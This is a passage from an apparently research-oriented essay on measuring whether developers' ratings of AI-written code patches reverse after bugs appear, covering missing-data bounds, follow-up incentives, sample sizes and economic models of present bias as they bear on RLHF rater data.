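Lee describes an alternative by Zhang and Rubin that doesn't need this assumption, provided the two reply rates add up to more than 100%. They do here, at 80% and 60%, but perhaps only 40 developers in each group would reply whether informed or not. Anywhere from 0 to 40 of them might have reversed in the informed group, and from 0 to 19 in the uninformed group. The effect could then be anything from −48 to 100 points, a range too wide to be useful.

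When the assumption holds, trimming can give a much narrower range than assuming the worst about every missing answer. At the end of the four-year Job Corps study, worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on wages ran from −75% to 80%. With trimming, Lee could reject effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. The width of the trimmed range depends on the difference in missing data between the groups, not on the total amount. In week 90, about 54% of wages were missing, yet the estimated range was only 4.2% to 4.3%.

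This is a good reason for a study of patches to keep reply rates equal by giving both groups the same payments and reminders. If the rates are equal and the effect on replying runs in only one direction, no ratings need to be trimmed.

### Preventing the losses

Collecting the missing ratings is better than correcting for their absence. The simplest way is to set a follow-up date for every patch at delivery and ask the developer for a rating on that date, even if they have already rated the patch again after a repair.

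If that is too expensive, the researcher can follow up every patch that broke and a random sample of those with no reported fault. In the example with 1,000 patches, that could mean all 50 that broke and 100 of the other 950. Each of the 100 then gets a weight of 9.5, so 2 reversals among them would count as 19. Adding the 30 reversals among the broken patches gives an estimated overall rate of $(30 + 19)/1000 = 4.9\%$. These weights are much more trustworthy than weights based on who chose to reply, because the researcher set each patch's chance of being selected. But the sample is small, and 2 reversals out of 100 are consistent with an overall rate anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

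A rejected patch can only get a second rating if someone tries it. After screening out patches that fail the tests or look unsafe, a team could use a random tenth of those it would otherwise reject and give each a weight of 10. The results wouldn't apply to the patches it screened out. When the team chooses between two working patches, it could also run the rejected one in a separate copy of the project to find at least the faults that appear without real users.

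METR's experience suggests that developers might resist such trials. A developer who knows she may have to use a patch she rejected could keep her most important work out of the study, or quietly rewrite the patch. METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from holding tasks back. It is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay, but a much shorter study would miss the bugs that appear late.

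Payment should therefore go mainly to the second rating. Vella and Blincoe entered people who completed both questionnaires in a prize draw for a gift card worth 200 New Zealand dollars. With about 95 people eligible, the draw was worth around 2 dollars to each of them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid $40, with bonuses up to a total of $100, but the bonuses rewarded regular daily check-ins and full written answers. A study of patches could pay $10 for the rating at delivery and $40 for the later one. The payment must be the same whatever the developer says and whether or not the patch broke.

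Better retention also makes a study much smaller. Detecting a reversal rate of 50% against 32% takes 116 completed pairs of patches in each group. BITE obtained both ratings for 39% of its conversations. At that rate, each group would have to start with

$$\frac{116}{0.39} \approx 298$$

pairs, or about 300. At the 60% retention of Vella and Blincoe's survey, 194 would be enough, and at 80%, 145. If only 4.5% of pairs involve a repair, the 2,600 pairs needed at delivery become about 6,600 at 39% retention.

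Starting with more pairs makes up for the lost sample size, but it doesn't make the people who reply any more typical. With 117 replies from 300 pairs, the worst-case range for the reversal rate is 61 points wide, and it would be just as wide with 30,000 pairs at the same reply rate. It would help more to pick 50 of the 183 missing pairs at random, phone the developers and offer them $100 each. If they answer for 45 of the 50, only about a tenth of the missing ratings remain unaccounted for, and the range shrinks to about 6 points plus sampling error.

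## What a reversal shows about time preference

A developer who no longer prefers patch A in April may have known in January that it would probably break. Perhaps she took it anyway because she wanted the 10 hours that week and the repair was three months away. Her choice would then reflect her time preference, the weight she gives a cost or benefit because of when it occurs.

Economists have spent decades trying to infer time preference from changed choices, and they have found it surprisingly hard. Yet some AI researchers take it for granted that raters favour immediate rewards too strongly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this assumption and proposes giving less weight in training to ratings that this bias has probably affected.

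### Two kinds of discounting

In *exponential discounting*, a benefit $t$ months away counts $\delta^t$ times as much as the same benefit today, where $\delta$ is usually a little below 1. Each extra month shrinks the benefit by the same proportion, so the passing of time alone never changes which of two options with fixed dates a person prefers. At ordinary rates, this discounting makes almost no difference to the patches. If an hour a year from now counts as 0.95 of an hour today, the 16-hour repair in three months counts as 15.8 hours.

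The *β-δ model* adds present bias. If $u_t$ is the benefit in month $t$, a person judges the whole stream of benefits today as

$$u_0 + \beta\left(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \delta^3 u_3 + \dots\right).$$

When β is 1, this is exponential discounting again. A β of 0.6 reduces the weight of every delayed outcome by 40%, whether it is one month away or twelve.

*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) cites an example from the psychologist George Ainslie. Most adults say they would rather have $50 immediately than $100 in two years, but almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. Exponential discounting can't explain this, because both choices involve the same two-year wait. The β-δ model can explain it. With β at 0.6 and a yearly δ of 0.9, $100 in two years is worth only $48.60 today, so the person takes the $50. When both payments are years away, β reduces them equally, and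 the person prefers the $100, which is worth $31.90 today, to the $50, which is worth $19.70. Other models can explain the pattern too, including the one in that paper, in which people's patience varies unpredictably.

### An optimist and an impatient developer

Suppose the true chance that patch A breaks is 50%, so it saves 2 hours on average, while patch B saves 5. If we ignore δ over three months, a developer who estimates that chance as $q$ values patch A at $10 - 16\beta q$ hours.

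An optimistic developer believes the chance is 30% and has no present bias. An impatient developer knows it is 50%, but has a β of 0.6. They value patch A at

$$10 - 16 \times 1 \times 0.3 = 5.2 \quad \text{and} \quad 10 - 16 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 5.2 \text{ hours.}$$

Both types of developer narrowly prefer patch A and reverse their preference if the repair comes. If a hundred developers of each type made this choice, about 50 in each group would reverse, and the average value of patch A would fall from 5.2 hours to 2 hours in both groups. The averaging test, which checks whether later ratings match earlier ones on average, would therefore detect that something was wrong but would not identify the problem.

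Choosing patch A shows only that the product of β and $q$ is below 5/16. An exact valuation of 5.2 hours shows that the product is 0.3, but still not how to divide it. Asking for a forecast at delivery solves this, since a valuation of $V$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{10 - V}{16q}.$$

A forecast of 50% gives a β of 0.6, and a forecast of 30% gives a β of 1. The researcher also has to ask how long each developer expects the repair to take. If the impatient developer expected 24 hours instead of 16, her β is 0.4, not 0.6.

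Telling the optimist the true risk makes her switch to patch B, but it doesn't help the impatient developer, who already knows it. An AI company could also misjudge patches by treating all its raters as impatient. If it assumed a β of 0.6, it would divide every later cost by 0.6 to compensate. For a patch with a 20% chance of needing repair, a patient and accurate developer gives the correct value of 6.8 hours. The company would change this to $10 - 3.2/0.6$, or about 4.7 hours, and wrongly rank the patch below patch B.

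### How strong present bias is

The example uses a β of 0.6 for convenience, but most people's β is probably higher. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gave an estimated β of 0.83.

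| β | Developer prefers patch A if she thinks the chance of repair is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.83 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 52% |

With a β of 0.83, present bias changes the developer's choice only if she puts the chance of repair between 31% and 38%. If she knows the chance is 50%, she values patch A at about 3.4 hours and takes patch B. So present bias of the usual size can produce a bad choice between nearly equal patches, but it probably doesn't explain why a developer would accept a much worse one.

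### How news can look like impatience

Economists often study time preference by asking people to choose in advance and then letting them revise the choice. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack for the following week, but only 20% still wanted it when the day came. Many researchers took this as evidence of present bias.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no present bias could have made the same choices. Suppose that on the day, each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full that they strongly prefer the healthy snack, by 5 units of satisfaction. Otherwise they prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because

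$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.2,$$

so the unhealthy one is slightly worse on average.

If 38% of people don't know how they will feel and the other 62% do, then about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance (all of the 38%, and a fifth of the 62%). On the day, only the 20% who feel full still want it, so about 30% have switched to the unhealthy snack and nobody has switched the other way. (An earlier version of the paper gives 38% for the switchers, but a fifth of that group feel full and don't switch.) This one-sided switching looks just like temptation, even though everyone has chosen sensibly.

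Strack and Taubinsky also show how much the estimate of β can depend on what people learn between the two choices. In their example, people plan to split a job equally between two days. When the first day arrives, they do 45% of the job that day on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The effort of doing a share $x$ in one day is $x^\gamma$ multiplied by a factor for how hard working happens to be that day. Each row below fits the data exactly.

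| What the person learns when the first day arrives | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard each day will be, with the days unrelated | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard the second day will be | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how hard the first day will be | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard the first day is, which strongly predicts the second | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard the first day is, which weakly predicts the second | 0.56 | 0.15 |

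Researchers have usually made the assumption in the top row. There, $\log \beta$ is $(\gamma - 1)m$, where $m$ is the average of $\log(x/(1-x))$ on the first day, about −0.2. If people learn only about the second day, the formula becomes

$$\log \beta = (\gamma - 1)m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma - 1)^2 v,$$

where $v$, about 0.25, is the variance of the same quantity. With γ at 3, the two terms are −0.4 and 0.5, so β rises from 0.67 to about 1.1 and the apparent impatience disappears.

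Nobody thinks people value the future eight times as much as the present, and both the highest and lowest values require strongly curved costs. But the range is still wide in real data. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that a well-known experiment on effort is consistent with any average β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme 20% of observations.

### When a reversal does contradict time consistency

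Strack and Taubinsky prove how extreme choices must be to rule out a time-consistent person with accurate expectations. Their main theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as shares of a job, when later preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the researcher knows the full earlier ranking and the later preferences contain no ties, the data contradict time consistency only when someone ranks one option above another in advance and *always* reverses that ranking later.

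With only two options, preferences are automatically single-peaked, and it is easy to see why the test is so strict. Suppose developers prefer patch A in January, and 95% of them prefer patch B in April. They can all be time-consistent if the 5% who still like patch A like it enough. If being stuck with patch A costs 1 unit in the bad cases and gains $M$ in the good ones, choosing it is sensible when

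$$0.05M - 0.95 > 0,$$

or when $M$ is above 19. Choices alone can't show that $M$ is smaller than that. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised choices in which the reversals were extreme enough to fail the test.

The theorem is about choices that people revise before they experience the results. Extending it to ratings made after an outcome also requires assuming that developers rank the finished patches in April as they would have chosen between them had they known what would happen. On that assumption, reversals can't rule out time consistency as long as patch A sometimes holds and developers still prefer it when it does. A study that followed up only the broken patches could therefore find a false contradiction with time consistency.

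Even a genuine contradiction wouldn't prove present bias, because overoptimism could also produce one. Strack and Taubinsky assume that a time-consistent person also has accurate expectations. If patches like A always broke but developers thought they usually kept working, everyone who preferred patch A in January would reverse that preference by April, however patient they were.

### What scores add to rankings

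A ranking shows which patch the developer prefers, and a score can also show by how much. Patch A saves 5 hours more than patch B if it holds and 11 hours less if it breaks. If she cares only about hours saved, choosing patch A makes sense only if she thinks it has at least about a 69% chance of holding. If half of such patches break, developers who prefer patch A can't all at once be patient, accurate about the odds and concerned only with hours. This conclusion depends on the sizes of the gain and loss, which reversals alone don't show.

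Ratings from 0 to 10 don't automatically have this advantage, because a drop from 8 to 6 may matter more or less to her than a drop from 4 to 2. Offering her gambles is one way to find out how much a broken patch matters to her. Suppose she is indifferent between patch B and a patch A with an 80% chance of holding. Compared with B, the gain when patch A holds, $g$, and the loss when it breaks, $\ell$, then satisfy $0.8g = 0.2\ell$, so the loss matters four times as much to her as the gain. Measured in hours, the loss would be only 2.2 times the gain. The difference may be because she dreads being called at night to fix the patch.

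The researcher must resolve the gambles immediately, with any repair due right away. Otherwise the answers will include the present bias that the study is meant to measure.

### Three ways to be consistent

Much of the evidence for present bias comes from asking people in one sitting about rewards at different delays, as in Ainslie's example. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both rewards got shorter. But Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, points out that clear evidence of inconsistency requires asking people about the same dated options twice, once in advance and once when the earlier option is due. Relatively few studies had done this.

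In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 and various amounts a week later. From their choices, he worked out the smallest amount each student would wait for.

| Choice | When students made it | Average amount needed to wait |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in week 0 or more in week 1 | Week 0 | $103.68 |
| $100 in week 4 or more in week 5 | Week 0 | $104.21 |
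| $100 in week 4 or more in week 5 | Week 4 | $104.92 |

A student can be consistent in three ways:

- *Stationarity* means that only the gap between the payments matters, so the amounts in the top two rows are equal.
- *Time invariance* means that a week's wait starting today matters equally whatever today's date is, so the top and bottom rows are equal.
- *Time consistency* means keeping to the same ranking of the same dated payments, so the bottom two rows are equal.

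Any two of these equalities imply the third. Answers that aren't stationary therefore show that a person is time-inconsistent only if that person is also time-invariant. Many earlier studies simply assumed time invariance.

Among the 117 students in the main experiment, 48% were exactly time-consistent, or almost 60% when Halevy allowed for small differences caused by the $1 steps between amounts. Of the 61 who weren't exactly consistent, 25 had stationary preferences, so a researcher who tested them only in week 0 would have found nothing unusual. Only 3 of the 117 exactly fitted the standard account of present bias. In week 0 they were more impatient about that day than about week 4, and when week 4 arrived they were as impatient about it as they had been about week 0. In a second experiment, 5 of 59 students fitted this account.

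Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students always took the $100 in at least one of the choices where it was immediate, and only 4 of these were time-invariant. Developers can similarly be short of time. If a developer has a deadline in January and a quiet April, an hour in January may be worth much more to her than an hour in April, so she could choose patch A without any present bias.

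Choices about money may also fail to reveal present bias that would appear in choices about work. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found very little time inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about effort. Halevy thinks this difference may be due to how they ran the two parts of the study. The effort results are still more relevant to a repair, which takes the developer hours of work.

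### From a reversal to present bias

Even after a researcher has used control outputs to rule out random changes, the developer's reversal shows that she was present-biased in January only if four premises hold. The repair must use her own time. She must have known in January how likely the repair was and how long it would take. She must value an hour equally at both ratings. When she looks back, she must weigh the past savings and the repair without bias toward either.

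The table shows five developers who all value patch A at 5.2 hours in January when the true chance of repair is 50%. The last two columns give their choices after the researcher tells them that the chance is 50% and that they would have to do the 16-hour repair themselves.

| Why she values patch A at 5.2 hours | Informed choice at delivery | Informed choice a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the chance of repair is 30% | B | B |
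| She expects the repair to take 9.6 hours | B | B |
| A colleague would do the repair, and she counts his hour as 0.6 of hers | B | B |
| She has a January deadline that makes an hour then worth 1.67 later hours | A | A |
| She has a β of 0.6 | A | B |

Only the present-biased developer plans to take patch B and then takes patch A. From a month away, the savings and the repair are both in the future, so β shrinks them equally and patch B is better, 5 hours to 2. At delivery the savings are immediate, so β shrinks only the repair.

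The developer with the deadline is not making a mistake if she is right about how important it is. If she hadn't known about the deadline a month earlier, she would have planned to take patch B and then switched to patch A, like the present-biased developer. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes a similar point, that inferring reversals from observed choices requires assumptions about how much people value things on different dates.

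Existing AI training data can't separate these cases. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and which one the rater preferred. They don't record what she expected to happen, whether she had a deadline or who would deal with any problems.

A code repository doesn't show whether a developer is present-biased either. A developer who leaves the repair until the last possible day may be present-biased or may have been waiting for a quieter week. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) proves that task completion times alone are not enough to identify people's time preferences.

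### Looking back at a finished repair

In April, the hours that patch A saved are three months old and the repair is recent. Suppose the developer gives each January hour a weight of $w$ compared with an hour of the repair. If patch A needed a repair of $R$ hours, she now prefers patch B when

$$10w - R < 5w, \quad \text{or} \quad R > 5w.$$

With the 16-hour repair, she reverses even if she weighs all hours equally. The weighting matters for smaller repairs. If the repair took 4 hours, patch A would still be worth more than patch B, 6 hours to 5, and a developer who weighs all hours equally wouldn't reverse. But if she now gives the January hours a weight of 0.7, patch A is worth 3 hours to her and patch B 3.5, so she reverses even if she was patient and well informed in January.

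People seem to discount past events, though not always in the same way as future ones. *A Wrinkle in Time* reports that people value future events more than equivalent events equally far in the past. Participants asked for more compensation for something they were going to do than for the same thing already done. Thinking about the future also produced stronger feelings, which statistically accounted for the difference. A 16-hour repair may therefore seem worse on the day the developer hears about it than a month after she finishes.

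That difference appeared when separate groups of people judged the past and future events, but not when the same people judged both. The researchers took this to mean that people consider the difference irrational and correct it when they notice it. Although the same developer gives both ratings, she gives them three months apart, so she may never compare them and could easily behave more like the separate groups.

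Time saved and time spent on repairs may also lose importance at different rates. In six studies with 1,077 participants in total, *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* found that people discount gains more than losses, although the difference was weaker for the past than for the future. If this applies to hours of work, the time patch A saved the developer will lose importance to her faster than the time she spent on the repair.

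A rating made in the middle of the repair is the hardest to interpret. Augenblick and Rabin found signs of "projection bias", the tendency to let current feelings affect judgements about other times. People wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when they had just finished some of the tedious work. A developer may similarly mark patch A down because she is tired after a full day on the repair. If she is present-biased, she will also give less weight to any time patch A will save her in later months than to the repair work still in front of her.

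Asking for the second rating a few weeks after the repair would be safer. Researchers could also measure the effect by randomly assigning developers to rate the patch either during the repair or a month later. Both groups would know that the patch broke, so a gap between their ratings would come mainly from the timing, or from learning during the work how long the repair takes.

### Change only the date of the repair

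The most direct way to isolate time preference is to tell developers everything about the repair at delivery and vary only when it would happen. Because real bugs can't be scheduled, an experiment can use small tasks instead. Suppose patch A saves the developer 50 minutes of work today, patch B saves 25, and patch A has a 35% chance of requiring an 80-minute repair. The repair, if needed, would start immediately for a random half of the developers and in a session three months later for the rest.

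If the repair is immediate, patch A is worth $50 - 0.35 \times 80 = 22$ minutes, and even a present-biased developer should choose patch B. If the repair is three months away and her β is 0.83, patch A is worth about 26.8 minutes to her, so she chooses it. A developer who privately thinks the chance of a repair is lower than 35% should think so whichever repair date she gets, so her optimism doesn't create a difference between the groups.

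The experiment uses a 35% chance because, at 50%, a developer with a β of 0.83 would choose patch B for either date, which could hide her present bias. Asking how many minutes each patch is worth would also help, but such valuations are noisy. If they have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, detecting the expected difference of 4.8 minutes would take about 280 people in each group.

A third group with a repair next week would help separate the two kinds of discounting. In the β-δ model, nearly all of the change happens between an immediate repair and one next week, whereas with exponential discounting it builds up steadily over the three months.

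Developers may also discount the later repair because they doubt it will happen. They might leave the study, or expect the researchers to forget. Halevy stresses that the future is uncertain in a way the present isn't, and discounting for that uncertainty can look like impatience. Researchers can hold back most of the payment until the final session, on the same date for everyone, so that developers lose money if they don't turn up. They should also forbid developers from giving the repair to an AI agent, because developers might expect agents to be better at it by then.

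### Ask before delivery as well as at delivery

A researcher could instead describe both patches to the developer a month before delivery, with the same risks and costs, and ask her to choose. She chooses again at delivery, when the savings are immediate. If she has learned nothing in between, present bias predicts a switch from patch B to patch A.

This comparison doesn't need a rating made after the consequences, so hindsight, outcome bias and memories of the repair can't affect it. Some developers will switch at random, so the comparison needs control pairs in which neither patch causes problems later. Switches from B to A should exceed switches from A to B by more than they do in the control pairs.

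The researcher must also give people a reason to take both choices seriously. In the main experiment, Halevy told students in advance that a coin toss would decide whether their earlier or later choice determined the payment. But this made the consequences of each choice uncertain. Reddinger (2025) tested the effect of such uncertainty with workers who divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. A coin toss could therefore hide some of the bias. In the second experiment, Halevy avoided the coin toss by paying students for their later choices only, without telling them in advance that they would choose again.

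It is hard to be sure that a developer has learned nothing in a month. She might find out that January will be unusually busy, and Strack and Taubinsky's argument would then apply in full. Adding an offer to commit to patch B in advance doesn't fix this, because they show that data on who accepts such offers still don't identify β. Nor do all unexplained switches come from discounting. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, followed people's plans over several dates and found widespread reversals that neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain. (Hyperbolic discounting is a close relative of the β-δ model.)

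One switch also reveals little about the person who made it. When another team tested people's food choices twice, their tendency to switch to unhealthier food in one test had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency in the other. Strack and Taubinsky calculate from this that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation in switching. Calling a developer impatient because she once changed her mind about a patch would usually be a mistake.

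### Price the patches in later money

Strack and Taubinsky's own solution is to have people state their preferences in units whose value doesn't change between the two dates. In their example, someone would give up $1 of later money in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 20% chance that they would pay $5 for the healthy snack and an 80% chance that they would pay $1 for the unhealthy one. The healthy snack is then worth an average of

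$$0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.20 \text{ dollars,}$$

and the fall from $1 to 20 cents is inconsistent, even though the person had learned something new.

For the patches, the researcher could ask the developer how much money, paid on 1 September whatever happens, would make patch A as attractive as patch B. Suppose an hour of work is worth $50 to her and she knows the chance of repair is 50%. A month before delivery, patch A's extra 5 hours of savings are worth $250 to her and the expected 8 hours of repair would cost her $400, so she would need $150 to accept patch A.

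At delivery, the savings are immediate but the repair and the payment are both still in the future. Measured in September money, patch A's advantage over patch B is now

$$\frac{250}{\beta} - 400 \text{ dollars.}$$

With a β of 1, she still needs $150 to accept patch A instead of patch B. With a β of 0.6, she would pay about $17 more for patch A than for patch B. The researcher can calculate β from this price change of about $167. An optimist who believes the chance is 30% would pay $10 more for patch A on both dates, so the researcher could tell from the unchanged price that her mistake isn't present bias.

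This method also works when some developers have busy weeks and others have quiet ones. If an hour at delivery is worth $70 to half the developers and $30 to the other half, the average is still $50. A single developer's price may be misleading, but the average change across many developers still gives the right β, as long as they had expected this mix of weeks. If everyone is unexpectedly busy, the average price will rise and the developers will look present-biased when they aren't.

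The payment should be small enough and far enough away that nothing the developer learns between the two questions changes what the money is worth to her. If she loses her job in that month, $150 in September may matter much more.
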